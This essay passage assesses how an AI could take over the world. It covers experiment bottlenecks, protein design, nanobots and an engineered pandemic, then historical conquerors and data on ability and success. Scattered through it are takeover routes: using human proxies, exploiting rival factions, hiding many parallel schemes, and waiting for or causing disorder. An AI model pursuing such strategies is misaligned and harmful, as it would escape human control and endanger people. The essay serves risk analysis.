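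*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, suggests that an AI could run experiments faster, use less material for each, run many at once, and choose better ones. Laboratory robots already did some of this by then. One machine could test 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using a tiny amount of each. *Think Twice* describes hypothetical warehouses full of such machines.

Running experiments in parallel helps most when none depends on another's result. A hundred independent month-long experiments take over eight years one after another but only a month if they all run together, and more equipment can't shorten that month. If each result determines what to try next, the AI could run the follow-ups to every possible result at the same time, but the number of experiments grows quickly. A sequence of ten experiments with two possible results each would require 1,023 experiments instead of ten.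 This approach fails if a later experiment uses something that an earlier one produced.

A warehouse of robots also costs a lot of money. An AI with a handful of rented chips would have to pay commercial laboratories instead, and people there might wonder what each order was for. A reader of *Contra EY* agreed that an AI would need plenty of trial and error to develop a major new technology. He expected it to be much faster than human researchers if people cooperated with it, but thought secrecy might slow it a great deal. An AI company's own model, working openly on an approved project, would have a large advantage here over a runaway copy.

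Choosing better experiments takes fewer resources. *Think Twice* supposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to find out, but this 100-fold reduction is a guess. The essay's evidence is about how little information people sometimes need. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits in principle. Nobody could have used those pixels to work out what a stranger outside the picture looked like, which is closer to what a scientist has to do.

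The essay's historical examples are better. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but no balloon is known to have carried anyone before 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to discover cells. A sufficiently clever person could apparently have made these advances much earlier with the materials at hand. But we pick out these combinations because we know they work. An ancient genius would also have had many promising ideas that didn't work, and would have had to try them to find out which ones did.

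The scientific literature also contains discoveries that nobody has put together yet. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described abnormally thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while another reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily. Hardly anyone had read both. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave his idea some support. An AI that has read everything should be good at finding such connections without a laboratory, but it would still need something like the trial before it could rely on the result.

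### Can simulation do the rest?

A reader of Kelly's essay objected that scientists already experiment on digital copies of real things, and that "the experimentation on the model IS the thinking". *Think Twice* makes the same argument at greater length. Someone would have to check each part of a model against reality, but only once. After that, an AI could run the verified parts millions of times faster than the real process and find rules of thumb so that it doesn't have to simulate every atom. Engineers do this now when they calculate the load on a bridge instead of building several to test them.

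*Contra EY* replies that simulation can replace experiments only if a computer can reproduce physical systems both perfectly and efficiently. Exact simulation can indeed be infeasible. In general, a full quantum description of just 300 particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the AI needs only an approximation good enough for its design, and it can choose a design that is easy to approximate. Bridge builders use straight beams of standard steel partly for this reason.

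A good approximation depends on knowing what to leave out. Bridge designers know that they can ignore individual atoms, and they learned from some famous collapses that they can't ignore the wind. An AI designing a kind of machine that nobody has ever built has no past failures to learn from, so it may have to build some of these machines and see how they fail.

### Protein folding as a test

Protein folding is the best test of these arguments, because both sides wrote about it before anyone solved it. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Yudkowsky's mail-order plan requires an AI to predict these shapes well enough to design new proteins. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

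AlphaFold predicts protein structures without running laboratory experiments, and it needed nothing like the planet-sized supercomputer that Yudkowsky's early critics had said would be necessary. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since 1971. Determining a single structure could take a scientist months or years. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for over 200 million proteins, nearly 1,200 for every measured structure in the training data.

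Kelly was right that the problem needed a great deal of data, but Yudkowsky was also right that a machine could learn much more from the existing data than people had. The experimental work for this one step shrank about a thousandfold, although a prediction is less reliable than a measurement. The saving applies only to that step, so if finding a protein's shape takes up a tenth of a project's time, doing it instantly saves only that tenth.

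*Contra EY* lists limitations of AlphaFold in 2022. It predicted one stable shape for each protein, although proteins change shape, and it left out other molecules that bind to them. A reader replied that it was odd to assume such a new tool would stop improving, and he was right. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with many other kinds of molecule. Researchers have also become much better at designing proteins that don't exist in nature, and David Baker shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for this work. But researchers still have to make the proteins they design and test which ones work.

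The same reader thought an AI could avoid most of this testing by using only proteins it could predict well and building its machine out of many simple parts. Suppose the machine needs 50 different parts, each with a 98 per cent chance of working as predicted. The chance that they all work is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the AI can try five independent designs, the chance that at least one works is about 90 per cent. On these invented figures, the AI would need some trial and error, but certainly not 30 years of it. But if the designs all failed for the same reason, such as a force the AI had misunderstood, four more attempts might not help. Each attempt would also require another laboratory order and another job for the helper.

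A more basic difficulty is that AlphaFold learned from an archive of solved examples. Nobody has built the kind of molecular factory Yudkowsky's plan requires, so no such archive exists for molecular factories.

### Diamond machines and living ones

In *AGI Ruin*, the molecular factory then builds what Yudkowsky calls diamondoid bacteria. These would be bacteria-sized machines, made from a diamond-like material, that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s and 1990s that tiny machines could build such materials by placing atoms one at a time.

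titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated how close anyone had come to this, with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had worked on the experimental side. Scientists have been able to move single atoms with special microscopes since 1989, but nobody has built a working machine out of diamond-like parts in this way, let alone one that copies itself. titotal couldn't find the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" anywhere on the internet before a tweet from 2021. An AI that wanted to build them would therefore have plenty of theory to read and hardly any test results. titotal simulates materials at this scale for a living but doesn't claim to be an expert on Drexler's proposal, and offered the investigation as a criticism of one route to takeover, not of AI risk in general.

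A common answer is that an AI could start from molecular machines that already exist in nature instead of inventing its own. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes bacteria as tiny machines that take their surroundings apart molecule by molecule and build exact copies of themselves. After 20 doublings, one bacterium has become more than a million. Bacteria therefore prove that self-copying molecular machines are possible. Yudkowsky's plan also starts with biological parts, in this case proteins, and uses diamond only at a later stage.

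But bacteria have had billions of years to take the planet apart and haven't done so, because they run out of food and other organisms have evolved defences against them. Defenders of the diamond version say this is why an AI would go beyond biology. They argue that natural selection had to work with soft materials in water, while a designer could use much stronger ones that living cells couldn't resist. They may be right, but their argument again depends on technology that nobody has tested. The closer an AI stays to existing biology, the less it has to discover, but the more its machines will share the weaknesses of living things. An engineered pandemic like Sable's is at the biological end of this range. It requires no new kind of matter, but people's bodies and behaviour vary, so the designer couldn't be sure of the outcome in advance.

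### Mathematics and an enzyme

Mathematics needs almost no experiments, so the formula puts hardly any limit on how much an AI could speed it up. A computer program can check a proof written in a suitable language, and an AI can keep trying proofs as often as its chips allow. In mathematics, an AI can come very close to improving by doing research against itself, as AlphaZero improved by playing Go against itself. The Napoleon critic had objected that an artificial scientist can't improve this way.

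AI has progressed extremely fast in mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best AI solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, when it was released in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with slightly fewer problems. The following month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

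An AI may need no physical experiments in the early steps of a takeover. Gwern's Clippy gets its first fortune from a mathematical flaw in a cryptocurrency, which is the kind of thing an AI could find by thought alone. An AI can also test a program by running it as soon as it has written it. Once it has money and machines, however, it may need a great many physical experiments for the invention that is supposed to defeat humanity.

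Progress in biology was slower that month. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from a laboratory the company had set up that year. CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. It was discovered when somebody noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic hoped Claude could find similar oddities in the huge DNA databases that other scientists had collected.

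Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. This work would have taken an expert weeks or months. If each agent cost $133 a day, as Bottleneck Labs' agents did, the search would have cost about $110,000, more than twice what Truth Terminal got from Andreessen. One agent noticed a series of short repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme made by one of the genes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* says that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the other gene's protein as parts of a larger system.

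Human scientists then did all the laboratory experiments. At the time of the announcement, nobody knew what the system does, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the results. If the search would have taken a person eight weeks, the agents did it 64 times as fast. But if the experiments take another eight weeks, the whole project is only about twice as fast.

Even the search may have depended more on people than Anthropic thought. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the *New York Times* that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. The group had been sharing its research with Claude, according to the Irish Times' reprint of that report, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's Russian-language summary, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио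 Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, reports that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

If Mestre is right, Claude repeated a discovery it had learned from him. If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found in less than a day something specialists had been working on for years, though they may have spent much of that time on questions Claude didn't answer. Outsiders can't yet tell which is right. In either case, the discovery depended on earlier laboratory work. Mestre says his group found part of the system by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, and that these are the same data Anthropic says Claude tracked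 down by itself.

Anthropic is also studying whether Claude can operate laboratory robots with little human help. If it can, an AI in such a laboratory would not need a person to mix anything, but would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

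## People who rose from obscurity to great power

An AI that couldn't quickly invent a decisive weapon might still gain power as some people have, by winning followers and taking over things that others built. The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book cited such people to argue that an AI with every human skill could gain power. Their careers show that one person can rise from obscurity to great power, but it is harder to tell from them how often this happens or whether intelligence was the cause.

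### Five careers

Zhu Yuanzhang was an orphan who founded China's Ming dynasty. Napoleon Bonaparte, an artillery officer from Corsica, became emperor of the French. Adolf Hitler lived in a men's hostel in Vienna before the First World War and later became dictator of Germany. Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, led the failed Taiping rebellion against China's Qing dynasty. The unknown inventor of bitcoin used the name Satoshi Nakamoto.

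| | Starting assets | Years taken | First followers | Disorder | Luck | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A little schooling in a monastery | 16, from joining a rebel army (1352) to the throne (1368) | Men from his home district | Famine, plague and the collapse of Mongol rule | An arrow killed his strongest rival | Died in power, 1398 |
| Napoleon | Minor nobility and a military education | 14, from his commission (1785) to First Consul (1799) | Fellow Corsicans, then his soldiers | Revolution and war | Another officer's wound gave him his first big command | Defeat and exile, 1815 |
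| Hitler | Army pay and a war record | 13, from joining a tiny party (1919) to chancellor (1933) | Members of that party | A lost war, then mass unemployment | In his failed coup of 1923, a bullet killed the man beside him | Defeat and suicide, 1945 |
| Hong | A classical education | 10, from his first preaching (1843) to the capture of Nanjing (1853) | A cousin and a neighbour | Ethnic feuds, banditry and a weakened government | Officials arrested his chief organiser and let him go | Died in 1864, weeks before Nanjing fell |
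| Satoshi | Skill at programming; the rest is unknown | About 2, from publishing the idea (2008) to leaving the project | Cryptographers on a mailing list | The financial crisis | Bitcoin's enormous later rise in price | Vanished in 2011 |

Of the four rulers, Zhu started with the least. Famine and disease killed his parents when he was in his teens, and he begged for food as a novice monk. He got an army by joining rebels who already had one, marrying their commander's adopted daughter, and gradually taking over after the commander died. Hitler also took over an existing organization. The German army trained him as a political speaker and sent him to report on a party with a few dozen members, and within two years he led it. Taking over an existing group avoids much of Kruel's regress, and an AI could try it with a struggling company or an online movement.

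Napoleon is a weaker example, because the king paid for his schooling and the army gave him a profession. The revolution then drove much of the officer corps abroad and left vacancies for those who stayed.

Disorder also helped the others a great deal. When Mongol rule in China collapsed, somebody was likely to take the throne, and Zhu's two main rivals were a fisherman's son and a salt smuggler. If either had beaten him, another man of obscure origins would have become emperor. Hitler's party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932. That rise owed more to six million Germans losing their jobs than to any growth in Hitler's abilities.

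Three of the four rulers lost the power they had won. Napoleon and Hitler kept attacking until a coalition of stronger countries defeated them. Hong's chief lieutenants began killing each other in 1856, and the Qing government then crushed the rebellion with some foreign help. Perhaps 20 to 30 million people died in the war. An AI that copied these careers exactly would do terrible damage but would usually not end up in control.

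Of these people, Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of bitcoin, is the most like a lone AI. Satoshi dealt with followers only in writing and never showed them a face or gave them a real name. Analysts estimate that Satoshi's computers earned about 1.1 million bitcoins in the currency's early days. At $100,000 a coin, a price bitcoin first reached in December 2024, these would be worth about $110 billion, although selling them all would drive the price down.

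However, Satoshi never commanded anyone. Programmers could check the code and early users could hope to get rich, so neither group had to trust or obey its author. The project carried on without Satoshi after 2011. This case is good evidence that somebody without a known identity can attract wealth and helpers by offering something useful, but hardly any evidence that such a person could make those helpers act against their own interests. We also don't know whether Satoshi was one person, or what job, savings and friends Satoshi had.

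### Three conquests

Conquerors are better evidence on whether a small force can overpower a much larger one. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of them to argue against the claim that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and controlled the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped its emperor at a meeting, and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo counts Afonso's plan as complete by 1513, which is generous because he failed to capture Aden that year, so he couldn't close the Red Sea to his competitors.

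Kokotajlo credits their success partly to technology, but doesn't think it was enough. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he points out that the Spaniards' guns were slow to reload and that many of the men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century capturing ports along the African coast.

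On this account, a takeover depends mostly on persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. A small AI might therefore win without using molecular machines or outgrowing the world economy, if it were somewhat better than its opponents at choosing friends and enemies.

Several readers objected that disease was the main reason Pizarro succeeded. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before him and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. By some estimates, 60 to 90 per cent of the population died within a few years. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa, where they lacked immunity to local diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

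Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso. He argued that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90 per cent, a force that seemed to beat an empire 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. He added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books.

He calculates as if an empire that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps a tenth of its strength. It may keep far less if the dead include those who gave the orders and those who knew how to carry them out. But he is right that disorder is common. An AI that could wait for a civil war or start an epidemic would not need to be as lucky as Pizarro was.

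Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards were at most about 1 per cent of the army. From the allies' point of view, they were using some well-armed foreigners to defeat an old enemy. Kokotajlo thinks this supports him, because the Spaniards recruited those allies and then ended up ruling them. The conquest does show how a newcomer can exploit other people's quarrels, but it doesn't show that a small force can win without many allies who share its goal for the time being.

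The objections about disease don't apply to Afonso, but his ships gave him a special advantage. Merchants in the Indian Ocean sailed with the monsoon, which made their routes and dates predictable, so a few strong ships and well-placed forts could control a great deal of trade. Holding ports is also much easier than ruling the countries behind them.

All three started with ships, weapons and trained men, and Kokotajlo admits that people may have received Cortés and Pizarro only because they claimed to represent a powerful king. Their conquests are therefore evidence about how an agent can grow and overpower others, but very little evidence about whether it can support itself starting from nothing.

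His explanation also complicates the comparison with AI, because if experience gave the conquistadors their advantage, an AI attempting its first takeover would lack that advantage. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might have the same effect as experience. An AI could also study every conquest on record, but so could its intended victims. Japan faced far stronger Western powers in the 1850s and had time to modernise before any of them conquered it.

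*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out further assumptions, including that there will be competing AIs and that some will expect to become weaker than the others. Cortés was in such a race because the Spanish governor had sent troops to arrest him. An AI with no rivals could be more patient.

### The people we don't remember

The record of conquerors, like that of cybercriminals, leaves out most of those who failed. When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. Many other orphans begged for food as Zhu did and died, and some of them may have been just as clever.

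Many people can rise from obscurity to great power even if the base rate is tiny. Roughly 30 billion people have lived since Zhu's birth in 1328. Suppose, to pick an invented number, that 1,000 of them rose from obscurity to rule a country. That would be a long list of successes, but only one person in 30 million would have done it.

That figure includes babies, people who didn't want power and people with no talent for politics, so it is a poor guide to the chances of a clever and ambitious AI. Suppose one person in 1,000 had enough talent, and nobody else could succeed. Then 30 million people had the talent, and one in 30,000 of them reached the top. If only one in 100 of them seriously tried, there were 300,000 attempts, and one in 300 succeeded.

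| Who counts as a case | Number | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 billion | 1 in 30 million |
| Everyone with enough talent | 30 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| Talented people who tried | 300,000 | 1 in 300 |

The same 1,000 biographies are consistent with all three rows. The bottom row is the most relevant to an AI that wants power, but nobody knows the true figure, because failed attempts leave few records unless they get as far as Hong's did.

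Even at 1 in 300, somebody would probably succeed if there were enough attempts, unless people became more careful after the first few failures.

### How clever are the people at the top?

Zhu and Napoleon never took an intelligence test, but for decades the Swedish armed forces gave one to nearly every young man in the country. Researchers can compare the results with what those men did later.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used data on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. At 18, the men had taken tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists had also interviewed them and scored their "noncognitive ability", which includes persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

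The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He had scored higher than 92 per cent in noncognitive ability and was taller than 74 per cent. When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive, he ranked above 95 per cent of men.

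So half of these men came from the top 5 per cent, which means that a man in that group was about ten times as likely as the average man to run a large company. But his chance was still only about one in 900. The ratios in the study imply that there were about 145 such chief executives over the seven years it covered, and about 72 of them came from the top 5 per cent, a group of some 65,000 men.

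Perhaps most of the others didn't want the job. The researchers suggest in a Science Norway article that many of the cleverest people may not think the pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. But about 18,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief had chosen careers in management. Ability and a suitable career helped a lot, but most of these men never ran a company of any size. If 72 of them became large-company chiefs, their chance was about one in 250.

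Founders are closer to the lone seed scenario than board-appointed managers are. On average, founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower than chief executives of companies without family control, equivalent to 1.5 to 3 points on the usual IQ scale. Founding a company may depend more on things the tests didn't measure, such as contacts or willingness to take risks.

The pattern is similar in politics. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the same kind of military tests to records of more than 200,000 candidates for Swedish local and national office, with test scores only for men born from 1951 to 1980. In cognitive ability, male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, higher than about 75 per cent of men, and male members of parliament scored 0.84 above, higher than about 80 per cent. Doctors scored higher than either group,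 which suggests that cognitive ability alone does not explain who gains political power.

The study also compared politicians with their own siblings. Elected politicians' lead over their siblings in cognitive ability was 70 per cent as large as their lead over the general population. For leadership scores, which came from an interview with a psychologist, it was 78 per cent as large. These results make it unlikely that clever politicians owe their positions only to privileged families. They are reasonable evidence that personal ability matters, though siblings can also differ in ambition, health and luck.

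Leadership and cognitive ability often don't go together. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between Swedish men's leadership and cognitive scores, where 1 would mean that one score exactly predicted the other. Among the professions compared, academic economists and political scientists had some of the highest cognitive scores and some of the lowest leadership scores.

Extra intelligence may stop making a difference at the very top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined 59,000 Swedish men and found a strong relation between ability and pay overall. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among doctors,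 judges, professors and members of parliament were also unrelated to cognitive ability. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), luck and social background probably play a major role, but the study covered only Swedish men and cognitive skills.

The levelling off may not be general. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary paper by Terviö (2023), found the opposite in similar data from Finland, where average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Among the best-paid 1 per cent, 29 per cent had the highest possible test score. Terviö couldn't explain why the two countries differ. Even in Finland, though, about one man in five scored higher than the average man in the best-paid 1 per cent.

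These studies suggest that high ability improves a person's chances considerably, but that most of the outcome depends on other things. Small advantages can still lead to huge rewards. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk observed that the richest people are just good enough to stay in charge of something that can grow to the size of the world economy, without being a million times as clever or hard-working as everyone else.

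### What an AI would have and lack

An AI could get around some of the limits that stopped these people. Napoleon could be in only one place at a time, and his marshals lost battles in Spain while he was elsewhere. An AI with enough machines could put a copy of its best general in charge of every army. Zhu trusted his officials so little that he had tens of thousands of people killed in purges, whereas an AI might use copies of itself as officials. It also wouldn't need sleep, and it wouldn't leave its empire to quarrelling heirs, as happened when the Mongol empire split in a war of succession.

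Being able to copy itself would also improve an AI's odds. A talented person gets perhaps one or two serious attempts at power in a lifetime, but an AI could try many small schemes at once under different names and abandon the ones that failed, as long as nobody connected them.

In other respects an AI would start in a worse position than Zhu. He could walk to a rebel camp and offer to fight. He raised his first soldiers from his home district, where people knew him. Most of Hong's early followers belonged to his own minority, the Hakka, and a fellow Corsican helped Napoleon get his command at the siege of Toulon. An AI has no home district or childhood friends. It can argue very persuasively with strangers, but these men asked their followers for much more than agreement about policy.

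An AI would also face legal barriers. Hitler had no citizenship of any country from 1925 to 1932, so he couldn't run for president of Germany until members of his party in the state of Brunswick gave him a government post that made him a German citizen. No official can make an AI a citizen this way under present law, but an AI could work through a human who already has citizenship, a bank account and a company.

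The human range of ability may also be too narrow to tell us much about a superintelligence. Differences in strength hardly explain which builders move the most earth in a year, but an excavator moves more than any of them. Someone who studied only the builders might wrongly conclude that strength doesn't matter. The Swedish tests can't distinguish well among the cleverest people, because their highest score covers the top 4 per cent. If ability follows a normal curve, only about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the average, so there are no careers to study at ten or twenty standard deviations.

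Sweden had only about 145 chief executives of large companies, no matter how clever the candidates were, and even a much cleverer candidate would have needed a board to appoint him. A superintelligence might find a way to power that didn't depend on such appointments, but we can't learn from human careers whether it would. Those careers are better evidence about AIs of roughly human ability, which would also exist first if Christiano is right about gradual progress. A single AI of that kind, with no allies, would probably fail, as most ambitious people do. Its best hope would be to make a great many attempts or to find a country that was already collapsing.
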